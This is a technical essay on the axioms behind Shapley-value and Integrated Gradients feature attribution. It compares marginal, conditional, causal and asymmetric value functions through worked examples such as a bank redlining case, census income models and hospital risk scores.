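MCI can fail in the same way. If feature 1 has value −1 alone, and feature 2 and the pair each have value 0, then feature 1 contributes −1 on its own and 0 when added to feature 2. Its MCI score is the larger of these, 0. But Catav and colleagues define MCI only for monotone value functions, so it wasn't meant to handle this case.

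Raskutti and colleagues stress that the null-player axiom requires a zero score for any feature that contributes nothing, but doesn't prevent a contributing feature from scoring zero too. Compliance with feature relevancy is stricter because it also rules out that second case. They add that, for Shapley values based on causal interventions, they know of no evidence that contributions commonly cancel exactly in practice.

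A zero score for one case is therefore little evidence that the model ignores the feature. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, with marginal expectations, a model ignores a feature if and only if the feature scores zero for every combination of the feature values in the data, including values that never occur together.

The proof is short for two features. Let a(x₂) be the average output when only x₂ is fixed, b(x₁) the average when only x₁ is fixed, and m the average when neither is. The score of x₁ is

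½ [b(x₁) − m] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − a(x₂)].

If this is always zero, then f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₂) − b(x₁) + m. Averaging both sides over x₂ gives b(x₁) = (the average of a) − b(x₁) + m, so b(x₁) is the same for every x₁. Therefore f depends only on x₂.

### Null players and dummy features

A feature is a null player if adding it to a subset never changes the subset's value, and a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Shapley's axioms guarantee a score of zero only for null players, so whether a dummy feature also scores zero depends on the value function.

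With a baseline value function, v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) are the model's outputs at two inputs that differ only in feature i. If i is a dummy feature, the outputs are equal, so i is also a null player. The same is true of marginal expectations, which average over many baselines. But a null player isn't always a dummy feature. Against an all-black baseline, for example, a penguin's black feathers are null players even if the model relies on them heavily.

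Conditional expectations can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's district, approving everyone who lives north of a river and rejecting everyone who lives south of it. Half the applicants live on each side. Everyone in the north belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the south to another. The table is for an approved applicant, with approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0.

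| Value function | v(none) | v(district) | v(group) | v(both) | Score of "district" | Score of "group" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Group" gets conditional credit for the same reason that lifting does in the moving company example. "Group" is a dummy feature but not a null player, so its score of 0.25 doesn't violate the null-player axiom.

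### The case against crediting unused features

The numbers in the bank example come from an abstract example by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They accept that the null-player axiom still holds for v, but argue that users care whether a feature affects the model.

Their argument is causal. They measure an input's influence by setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs alone, because a model's inputs cause its output. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, as they do in the marginal expectation. The analyst changes only the numbers that enter the model, so there is no need to know how district and ethnic group influence each other in the world.

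Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal expectations are the correct choice, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately made it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional scores could lead to false accusations. If a company must not use a certain feature and doesn't use it, these scores may still give the feature substantial credit, and an auditor may conclude that the company broke the rule. Their linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to real data, used only three of ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional expectations gave the other seven non-zero scores, while the baseline value function gave them all zero.

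Kumar and colleagues also point out that once unused features can receive credit, the analyst has to decide which ones to include. If the bank's records contained eight more facts that reveal the side of the river, such as the applicant's school or bus route, all ten features would have conditional scores of 0.05. The score for "district" would have fallen from 0.25, although neither the model nor the applicants had changed. Two auditors with different lists of features could therefore reach different conclusions about the same bank.

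### The case for crediting them

A bank's model can reject every member of one ethnic group even though the marginal score for "group" is zero. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for detecting this kind of effect. Its motivating example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which are closely linked to race in segregated cities.

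Their method changes the other features as little as possible until nothing in them can predict the feature under audit, then measures how much accuracy the model loses on the altered data. In the bank example, "district" reveals "group" completely, so every applicant would have to get the same district. The model would then make the same prediction for everyone, and any resulting loss of accuracy would measure the indirect influence of "group". Adler and colleagues don't use Shapley values, but their method, like conditional expectations, counts what a feature reveals about the others.

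*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows how a company could exploit marginal scores to hide its model's use of sex. If the other features reveal an applicant's sex, the company can replace "sex" in the model with a formula based on those features. The new model makes the same decision for every real applicant, but its marginal score for sex is zero. Conditional scores don't change, because they depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs.

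One experiment used a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After further training with a penalty for depending on sex, the network still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional scores were similar before and after. A marginal score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair.

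In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues tested whether the scores identify the right features. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features that normally agree with one another. In 1% of the cases, five features disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. Those five features should have had the five highest scores. Scores based on marginal expectations failed this test in a quarter of the cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. Scores based on conditional expectations failed far less often.

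The marginal scores failed because combining values from different cases creates new outliers. This is a weakness, but the test also favors conditional scores because it defines the right answer by how the data were generated.

### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

Much of this dispute comes from the difference between explaining a model and explaining data. Raskutti and colleagues make a similar distinction for fairness. Under demographic parity, group membership is irrelevant if members get each decision as often as everyone else. Under other definitions, it is irrelevant if changing only that input wouldn't change the output. The bank's approval rates are 100% and 0%, so it fails the first test, but it passes the second.

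Neither score is a good substitute for these tests. An auditor can check demographic parity by comparing approval rates, without Shapley values. The bank also can't tell what to fix from a conditional score of 0.25 for "group", because the score would be the same if the model used "group" instead of "district". Marginal scores differ between these two models, so they are more useful to an engineer, unless someone has built the model to produce misleading scores.

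Common practice also doesn't settle whether to use conditional or marginal expectations. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional expectations as standard, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say marginal ones are more widely used. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents both arguments and mainly uses conditional expectations.

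Two programs based on conditional expectations can disagree about whether an unused feature scores zero. Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional version of TreeSHAP estimates its expectations from the trees themselves. The trees contain no information about features the model doesn't use, so those features score zero.

### The data-model inconsistency theorem

Harel and colleagues turn this conflict into a theorem. They combine triviality with two other requirements:

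- Dummy feature: if changing a feature never changes a model's output, the feature scores zero for that model.
- Data-model equivalence: if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature has the same score for the model as for the data.

Data-model equivalence matters to a biologist who wants a model's important genes to be the important genes for the disease.

The theorem shows that the three requirements can hold together only if the value function is zero for every subset. The proof uses data in which two features, F and G, are exact copies of each other and together determine the outcome.

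1. Take one model that predicts the outcome from F alone and another that predicts it from G alone. Both are perfect.
2. By data-model equivalence, F has the same score for the data as for either model, and so does G.
3. G is a dummy feature in the model that uses F, so G scores zero for the data. F is a dummy feature in the model that uses G, so F also scores zero for the data.
4. Any other feature is a dummy feature in both models, so every feature in the data scores zero.
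5. By "no lost value", a subset with a non-zero value would have to contain a feature with a non-zero score. There are none, so v(S) = 0 for every S.

In other words, features that determine the outcome would have to be worthless.

The proof depends on applying the two added requirements to different inputs. The model that uses F and the model that uses G agree on every real case but disagree on any input where F and G differ. Data-model equivalence excludes such inputs because they never occur. The dummy-feature requirement has to include them, because no two real cases differ only in F. If it covered only real cases, F would count as a dummy feature even in the model that uses only F.

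Exact copies are rare, but the problem also arises with similar features. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed had unstable importance rankings, meaning that retraining the model could reverse the order of two features.

### Which requirement to give up

The bank example shows that any two of the three requirements can hold at the same time. "District" and "group" are copies of each other, so a model that uses only "group" would make the same decisions as the original. The table gives the scores of "district" and "group", in that order, for an approved applicant.

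| Method | Model uses "district" | Model uses "group" | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, marginal | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 | Data-model equivalence |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | Dummy feature |
| Ablation, conditional | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No lost value |

Supporters of marginal expectations have to give up data-model equivalence. This is a small loss for them, because they want to explain a particular model. Janzing and colleagues say that their causal claims concern only the model's inputs and output, not the world outside the computer.

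Conditional expectations violate the dummy-feature requirement but give full data-model equivalence. If a model always predicts the outcome Y, the conditional expectation of its output is the conditional expectation of Y, so the model and the data have the same value function. In an experiment predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, Frye and colleagues found that the conditional scores of one model closely matched Shapley values based on the accuracy of 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten features.

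Catav and colleagues are in the same position, since MCI gives exact copies the same score whether or not a model uses both.

Giving up "no lost value" suits someone who wants to know whether one feature can be removed while all the others remain. For that question, zero is the correct score for each copy.

One can also avoid the choice by merging the copies into one feature, as in Harel and colleagues' separable sets. This removes the conflict because both models then use the merged feature. *The Attribution Impossibility* instead recommends averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models, and reports that 25 models are enough to reduce ranking reversals to below 1%. If half the retrained models used "district" and half used "group", each feature's average marginal score would be 0.25, the same as its conditional score. But these averages describe a collection of models, so they don't show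 which feature the bank's own model uses.

### Efficiency in place of triviality

The theorem has a gap, because Shapley values can violate "no lost value" when v is not monotone. A supporter of SHAP could therefore reject triviality without giving up any of Shapley's axioms. But replacing "no lost value" with efficiency, which Shapley values always satisfy, gives nearly the same result.

The first four steps of the proof don't use triviality, so every feature in the data still scores zero. By efficiency the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), so v(N) = v(∅), although some smaller subsets may now have other values. In the bank example v(N) is 1 and v(∅) is 0.5, so no method that satisfies efficiency can meet both of the other requirements.

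If v is also monotone, the full original conclusion holds, because the value of every subset lies between v(∅) and v(N), so all these values are zero when v(∅) = 0. The efficiency version doesn't apply to MCI, whose scores needn't sum to v(N), but the original theorem does, because MCI satisfies triviality for monotone value functions. Neither version applies to ablation, which satisfies neither efficiency nor "no lost value".

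## Symmetry between players: equal treatment, anonymity and weights

In the bank example, with conditional expectations, "district" and "group" each score 0.25 because they make the same marginal contributions. An analyst who knows that ethnic group influences where people live, and not the reverse, may want to give them different scores. To do so, she has to give up Shapley's symmetry axiom.

### Two forms of symmetry

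Game theorists use "symmetry" for two requirements on an importance function φ. Both concern the value function, unlike the versions of symmetry that compare the model's inputs.

- Equal treatment, the form on Shapley's list: two features with the same marginal contributions get the same score.
- Anonymity: let σ be a relabelling of the features, and let σv be the relabelled value function, so that σv(σ(S)) = v(S) for every S. Then φ_σ(i)(σv) = φ_i(v).

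Equal treatment is about the scores of two features in the same value function, while anonymity is about whether one feature keeps its score when it is renamed, as when someone reorders the columns of a spreadsheet.

Anonymity implies equal treatment. If i and j make the same marginal contributions, swapping their names leaves the value function v unchanged. Subsets that contain both or neither stay the same, and a subset that contains only one of them is exchanged with a subset of the same value. By anonymity, j's score after the swap equals i's score before it. Since v is unchanged, i and j have the same score.

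Equal treatment does not imply anonymity. Suppose a rule uses the Shapley value whenever at least two features are interchangeable, and otherwise gives each feature its marginal contribution when features are added in alphabetical order. The rule satisfies equal treatment, because that axiom applies only where the rule uses the Shapley value. Now let v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 3. A and B aren't interchangeable, so A scores 1 and B scores 2. If we swap their names, the feature that is worth 1 alone becomes B and is added second, so its score rises from 1 to 3, which violates anonymity.

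### Why either form leads to the Shapley value

The uniqueness proofs for Shapley's and Young's theorems use only the equal treatment form of symmetry, to divide credit among interchangeable features. They also work with anonymity, since it implies equal treatment. The Shapley value satisfies both forms because it averages over all orders of the features, and relabelling the features only relabels the orders. An analyst who accepts the other axioms therefore gets the same scores from either form.

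The alphabetical rule can violate anonymity only because it also violates additivity and marginality. The value function w with w(A) = w(B) = 1 and w(AB) = 4 shows the conflict with marginality. A contributes 1 to the empty set and 3 to B in both v and w, so marginality requires A to have the same score in both. In the renamed version of v, B makes those contributions, so B must have the same score there as in w. Equal treatment gives A and B equal scores in w, so the feature must keep its score when it is renamed, as anonymity requires.

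Van Batenburg proves the general result by constructing a value function like w for any pair of features. Every relabelling is a series of swaps, so strong monotonicity and equal treatment together imply anonymity.

Malawski (2002), in *Equal treatment, symmetry and Banzhaf value axiomatizations*, proved that the two forms are equivalent for linear scores with the dummy player property, which requires a player who always adds the same amount to receive that amount. In 2020 Malawski showed that the equivalence also holds for additive scores that satisfy either efficiency or the null-player axiom, and for any score that satisfies marginality. The distinction therefore matters mainly for unusual rules like the alphabetical one.

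### The missing axiom in the SHAP paper

Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their 2017 list of axioms because they thought consistency implied it. Van Batenburg refutes this with a rule that removes features in a fixed order and gives each one the resulting drop in value. Let v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3. Removing feature 1 lowers the value from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 lowers it to 0. The scores are 2 and 1, although the features are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

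This rule has all three properties on Lundberg and Lee's 2017 list. It satisfies local accuracy because the drops sum to v(N) − v(∅). It gives absent features zero, as missingness requires. It is consistent because each score is a single marginal contribution. In their argument, Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that the scores swap too, which amounts to assuming symmetry.

Equal treatment can conflict with missingness and local accuracy when part of the input is absent, for instance because a measurement failed. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 2. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero. The two features are interchangeable in v, so equal treatment gives feature 1 zero as well. But the input contains only feature 1, so local accuracy requires the scores to sum to v(1) − v(∅) = 1, not 0.

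Van Batenburg solves this with restricted symmetry, which compares only features that are present, and only across subsets of present features. This example has no such pair, so feature 1 can score 1. He restricts consistency in the same way and proves that only the Shapley values of the present features satisfy the corrected axioms. If no feature is absent, the restricted and unrestricted axioms are the same.

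He also found that the formula printed in the SHAP paper can violate local accuracy. In an example with two features present and one absent, the formula gives each present feature a score of 1/2, but their scores should sum to 2.

### Scores that remain without symmetry

The fixed-order rule is a random-order value. Like the Shapley value, a random-order value averages marginal contributions over the possible orders, but the analyst can choose any probabilities for those orders. In the three-feature example, requiring A to come before its duplicate B leaves the orders ABC, ACB and CAB. If these are equally likely, A scores (12 + 12 + 18)/3 = 14, B scores 0 and C scores (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4, compared with Shapley scores of 7, 7 and 4.

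Lee and colleagues cite Robert Weber's 1988 theorem that random-order values are exactly the scores that satisfy four axioms. Three are Shapley's efficiency, linearity (which extends additivity to multiples) and null-player axioms. The fourth is a monotonicity axiom, which requires that no feature get a negative score if v is monotone. Without it, some orders could have negative weights. For example, a weight of 2 on the order A, B, C and −1 on B, A, C gives A, B and C scores of 24, −12 and 6. These sum to 18, but −12 is an absurd score for B, which never reduces accuracy.

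A similar result holds for Young's approach. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, proves that with at least three features, random-order values are the only scores that satisfy marginality, efficiency, the null-player axiom and a different monotonicity axiom. This axiom requires that a feature's score not fall when subsets that contain it gain value and all others stay the same.

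The null-player axiom has to be on this list because it follows from Young's axioms only when symmetry is among them. For example, a rule could score each of three features by its marginal contribution in a fixed order, then always move 1/3 of a point from each of two features to the third. This rule is efficient and strongly monotone, but a null player can score −1/3.

With two features, other rules are possible. One such rule gives feature 1 the smaller of its two marginal contributions and feature 2 the larger of its two. The scores always sum to v(12), and the rule satisfies all the axioms on Khmelnitskaya's list. It isn't a random-order value, because the order it uses depends on v.

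Weighted Shapley values, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet studied in 1987, are random-order values based on a positive weight for each feature. The members of a set share its pure effect in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If A has a weight of 2 in the three-feature example and the others have a weight of 1, A's score is

12 − 12 × 2/3 + 6 × 2/3 − 6 × 2/4 = 5.

B scores 9.5 and C scores 3.5. The extra weight lowers A's score from 7 to 5, because A and B have a joint effect of −12 and A now receives a larger share of it. When features work only in combination, extra weight raises the score instead. For the two coin flips that are worth 50 points together and nothing alone, doubling one flip's weight raises its score from 25 to 33.3. A weight is therefore a poor way to record how important a feature seems.

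Lee and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that explains this. It picks the last feature in the order with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next-to-last in the same way from those that remain, and so on. Features with larger weights therefore tend to come later, when a feature adds less if it duplicates earlier ones and more if it complements them.

Semivalues satisfy symmetry but need not satisfy efficiency. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* defines them as weighted averages of marginal contributions in which a subset's weight depends only on its size. The Banzhaf, bivariate and ablation scores are semivalues, but the Shapley value is the only semivalue that is efficient for every v. MCI isn't a semivalue, because the subset that gives the largest contribution changes with v.

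### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, choose the orders to reflect what an analyst knows about causes. They use the conditional expectation as the value function. They accept symmetry as a reasonable starting point but note that it forces an equal split between features that carry the same information about the model's output. If one of these features completely determines the other, an analyst may prefer to credit only the cause.

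Their distal approach adds causes before effects, and their proximate approach does the reverse. The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph, since any pair of features without a known order can appear in either order. For the approved applicant in the bank example, suppose that ethnic group influences district.

| Orders used | Score of "group" | Score of "district" |
|---|---|---|
| Both, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |
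| Group first (distal) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| District first (proximate) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Weber proved that these scores are the only ones that satisfy monotonicity and Shapley's other three axioms. Frye and colleagues state the result without monotonicity, but the example with negative weights shows that it is needed.

They tested the distal approach on a neural network that predicts income from census data, putting age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the distal order gives it the credit for the information it shares with them.

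A test of fairness applied a variant of the proximate approach to two artificial datasets of college admissions. In the fair dataset, colleges admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair dataset, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record, and colleges admitted 64% of men and 36% of women. With department placed before gender, gender scored about zero in the fair dataset and clearly above zero in the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were non-zero in both, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

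This result is useful because the admission rates alone look almost the same. But the test works only if choice of department is a legitimate reason for the gap. In the bank example, placing district first gives "group" a score of zero even though the bank rejects every member of one group. A regulator worried about redlining wouldn't accept district as a legitimate reason, and the axioms don't determine whether she should.

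Another experiment used one-second brain recordings, each with 178 time steps, to detect epileptic seizures. With the steps in time order, the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The asymmetric scores correctly show that later steps add little once the model has the first 25, but this doesn't mean the first 25 are special, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a continuing signal.

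The same experiment showed that asymmetric scores can help with feature selection. If the features in a set U come before all others, their scores sum to the accuracy that the model gains from U alone. Frye and colleagues trained separate models on longer and longer parts of the recordings, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals of the scores. In the three-feature example, placing A and C before B gives 15 points to A, 3 to C and 0 to B, so A and C alone retain all 18 points. The analyst still has to choose which set to test, because the scores don't identify the best one.

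### When the later feature gets the credit

Placing a feature first raises its score only if it shares information with later features. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) shows that placing a feature first lowers its score when features work in combination, because the feature that completes the combination gets all the credit.

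In one of their examples, the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. X₁ alone explains 32 of the outcome's variance of 128, and adding X₂ explains the other 96. X₂ gets three times as much credit as X₁, although the two are interchangeable in the formula. If the outcome is X₁ × X₂ instead, X₁ gets no credit. An engineer who puts X₁ first because they suspect it is the root cause of a fault would then look for the cause in the wrong place.

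They found the same pattern in data on violent crime in 2,215 American communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.6% of the variance in crime rates, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.2%. Together they explain 22.7%, more than the sum of 16.8%, even though the two are strongly correlated, so whichever is added second gets much more credit than it would get alone.

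Kelen and colleagues recommend additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature and so can't represent most combinations of this kind. They prove that with an additive model, the order of two independent features doesn't affect their scores. In the crime data, an additive model with the same two features explains only 10.8% of the variance, and the second feature gets a lower score than it would alone.

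Using an additive model can reduce accuracy. With all 124 features, an additive model of crime leaves 41% of the variance unexplained, compared with 38% for an unrestricted model. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, the figures are 83% and 63%. Additive models also don't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Linear models still have a problem when two measurements contain the same large error with opposite signs. Neither is much use alone, but their sum is accurate, so whichever is added second gets nearly all the credit.

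Causal order creates another problem when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that asymmetric scores are then sensitive to intermediate steps. Suppose the outcome is an infection that raises the level of a protein, which in turn causes a fever. The protein comes before the fever in causal order, so if the protein level reveals everything about the infection that the fever does, the fever scores zero. If the chain instead ran from a cause through an intermediate step to the outcome, the initial cause would come first and keep its full credit.

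Restricting the orders can save computation by reducing the number of subsets that need values. In a mobile-network dataset with ten groups of features, Kelen and colleagues needed 62 subsets instead of 1,024. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that exact asymmetric scores can be computed in polynomial time in some settings where computing SHAP is #P-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

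### Priority-aware Shapley values

Lee and colleagues combine required orders with weights. They construct each order from the back. At each step, the candidates for the last open place are the features that don't have to come before any other remaining feature. The probability of an order is proportional to a product with one factor for each step:

(weight of the chosen feature) × (number of candidates) / (total weight of the candidates).

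In the three-feature example, suppose A must come before B, C has weight 2, and A and B each have weight 1.

| Order | Product | Probability | A contributes | B contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/3 | 1/2 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 8/9 | 1/3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 4/9 | 1/6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With equal weights, every product is 1 and the scores return to 14, 0 and 4. The formula includes the number of candidates to ensure this. Without it, the order A, B, C would have a probability of 1/2 even with equal weights.

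Lee and colleagues derive the method from Weber's axioms, another axiom called maximal support, and some conditions on the probabilities of the orders. Maximal support applies to a unanimity game whose set contains everything that has to come before its members. Only members that don't have to precede another member can get credit. If A must come before B, B gets all the credit for u_AB. This suits copies, because the joint effect of an original and its copy is a loss, which should go to the copy. It is harder to defend when A and B achieve something together that neither could achieve alone, the situation Kelen and colleagues warn about.

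One experiment scored training images instead of features. Eight providers each supplied 100 images of handwritten digits. One provider supplied originals, one copied other people's images, and one copied images and changed their labels at random. Ordinary Shapley values gave the copier too much credit, but requiring originals to come before images derived from them made the copier's value negative. Giving suspect providers higher weights moved their images later in the order and reduced their values further.

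Lee and colleagues also repeated the census experiment with two causal graphs. One put the same four features first, and the other added more detailed relations, such as education before occupation. The scores changed noticeably. Deleting or adding a single link in the detailed graph shifted the scores by less than 5% overall in most cases, but a few links had much larger effects. When they varied one feature's weight at a time, the score for marital status was stable, but those for native country and relationship were not. Anyone who reports asymmetric scores should run checks like these, since a causal graph is usually partly guesswork.

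### Does causal order justify unequal credit?

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that an analyst can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. They put this knowledge into the value function, where v(S) is the model's expected output under an intervention that sets the features in S to their actual values. Setting a feature this way changes its effects but not its causes.

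Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 for each degree above the annual average. One winter day is 4 degrees below the annual average, so the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than average. Season affects temperature, and a normal winter day is 10 degrees below the annual average, so v is −1,000 if we know only the season and −400 if we know the temperature.

| Method | Score of "season" | Score of "temperature" |
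|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation, both orders | 0 | −400 |
| Causal value function, both orders | −500 | 100 |
| Causal value function, season first | −1,000 | 600 |

The marginal scores would be the same on an autumn day with the same temperature, although 4 degrees below average might be cold for autumn. Heskes and colleagues saw this in real data from Washington, D.C., for an October day and a December day, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric scores attributed them mostly to season, and symmetric causal scores divided the credit between temperature and season.

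The causal value function also avoids crediting a feature that the model doesn't use, which can happen with conditional expectations. If a model predicts hotel bookings from season alone, temperature still gets credit under conditional expectations because it carries information about the season. Its causal score is zero because changing the temperature wouldn't change the season.

Heskes and colleagues also object that asymmetric scores can change when someone adds a causal link that has no effect. Take a model that outputs 1 if two independent coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. When they differ, each flip has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds a causal link of strength zero from the first flip to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The coins and the model have not changed, so this is a strong objection to using asymmetric scores when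 the causal graph is uncertain.

They concede that people often blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours putting causes first. They base their preference for symmetric scores on theories of how people judge causes, and say user studies still need to test it. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both kinds of score in R and Python. Users supply a partial causal order, and for causal scores they also state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

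The causal value function settles only part of the dispute in the bank example. Suppose ethnic group completely determines district. If the model uses only "group", setting the district doesn't change the output, so "group" gets the full 0.5 and equal treatment doesn't apply. If the model uses only "district", setting either feature determines the output, and the two still get 0.25 each. Frye and colleagues would let the analyst give all the credit to "group" in this second case. That suits a regulator who asks how membership of a group leads to rejection, but an engineer who has to change the model needs to know that it uses "district". The causal order is the same for both, so it can't justify unequal credit unless the analyst also specifies what the scores are meant to explain.

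## Symmetry of the model: when interchangeable inputs should score the same

Equal treatment and anonymity concern the value function. Other symmetry axioms concern the model's formula. A model is symmetric in two features if swapping their values never changes the output, as in f = x + y. Taimeskhanov and Garreau distinguish two requirements for such a model:

- Weak symmetry: x and y get the same score whenever their values in the input are equal.
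- Strong symmetry: x and y get the same score at every input.

Suppose f adds up the monthly profits of two shops. One shop makes $3,000, the other makes $1,000, and the baseline is zero for both. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to $4,000, so strong symmetry forces each shop's score to be $2,000. Baseline Shapley gives $3,000 and $1,000, because each shop adds its own profit whichever is added first. Weak symmetry doesn't apply, since the two profits differ.

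An owner who asks where this month's profit came from needs scores of 3 and 1. Scores of 2 and 2 fit a different question, which an accountant looking for a mistake in the formula might ask: whether the formula treats the two shops alike. But a score of 2 still depends on this month's profits, which have nothing to do with the formula. If one shop made 3 and the other lost 3, strong symmetry and efficiency would give both shops zero, so the scores would not show the loss.

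### Why strong symmetry conflicts with linear models

For a linear model, most people would expect a feature's local score to be its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Three familiar axioms force this answer in the shops example. If the model were just x, y would be a dummy feature and score 0, so by efficiency x would score 3. If the model were just y, x would score 0 and y would score 1. By additivity, x therefore scores 3 and y scores 1 in the model x + y, which violates strong symmetry.

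Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the same conflict using models that output 1 when a feature is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three axioms, so neither can satisfy strong symmetry. A rule that divides the change in output equally among the features the model uses does satisfy it, but violates additivity.

Global scores avoid this conflict. Verdinelli and Wasserman's linear agreement gives each feature the square of its coefficient, so both shops score 1 regardless of what they earned this month. It is reasonable to require strong symmetry of a score that describes the formula, but not of one that explains a single output.

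### Unequal baselines and unequal data

Even when two inputs are equal, their scores can differ if the features have different reference values, or baselines. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore applies its symmetry axiom only when the two features have equal inputs and equal baselines. Yeh and colleagues also require that swapping the features leaves the data density unchanged.

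For example, a hospital gives patients one risk point for smoking and one for high blood pressure. Among its patients, 15% have both, 5% only smoke, 35% only have high blood pressure and 45% have neither. The table explains the score of 2 for a patient with both.

| Value function | Reference | Smoking | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Patient with neither | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline | Patient with high blood pressure only | 1 | 0 |
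| Marginal | All patients | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | All patients | 0.875 | 0.425 |
| Joint baseline | Patient with neither | 0 | 0.3 |

The formula treats the two risks identically in every row. Smoking gets a higher marginal score because only 20% of patients smoke, while 50% have high blood pressure, so smoking sets this patient further from the average. In the last row, the two risks have the same baseline value but are distributed differently in the data, which affects the scores because the joint baseline value function multiplies the output by the share of patients with each combination. Smoking contributes 0.05 when added first and −0.05 when added second, so it scores zero.

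None of these results is an error. A doctor comparing the patient with other patients may want smoking to score higher, while someone checking the formula should use equal baselines. For methods that average over many baselines, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) requires the two features' baselines to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change the distribution of baselines.

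### Does symmetry single out the straight path?

Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients by claiming that it is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A path method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps. At each step, it adds to each feature's score the model's slope in that feature multiplied by the distance the feature moves. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, but the scores sum to the change in output along any path.

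Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is only partly right. They use the model x₁ × x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature a score of 1/2, but the curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, which violates the axiom.

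A general theorem covers paths on which each feature moves in only one direction. If two features start equal and end equal, the path preserves symmetry exactly when they stay equal throughout. Otherwise, one can construct a symmetric model that changes only where the path separates the two features, and they get different scores.

The symmetry axiom doesn't apply when the inputs or baselines differ, so the path can bend in those cases. For example, a method can preserve symmetry while raising all features from zero at the same speed and stopping each one when it reaches its value. For the input (1, 3), the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 3). With the model x₁ × x₂, the first part gives each feature 0.5 and the second gives x₂ another 2, so the scores are 0.5 and 2.5. Integrated Gradients, which also preserves symmetry, gives each feature 1.5.

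Lerma and Lucas give a different counterexample, which they admit is artificial, and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path. But researchers have proposed curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model to reduce noise and proves that the method preserves symmetry. *IG2* (2024) proves a version of the symmetry axiom that doesn't require equal baseline values.

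Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the uniqueness claim by adding affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing a feature's unit or zero point must not change the scores. If every feature differs from its baseline, an analyst can shift and rescale the features so that every baseline is 0 and every input is 1. Symmetry then requires the straight path, which is also straight in the original units.

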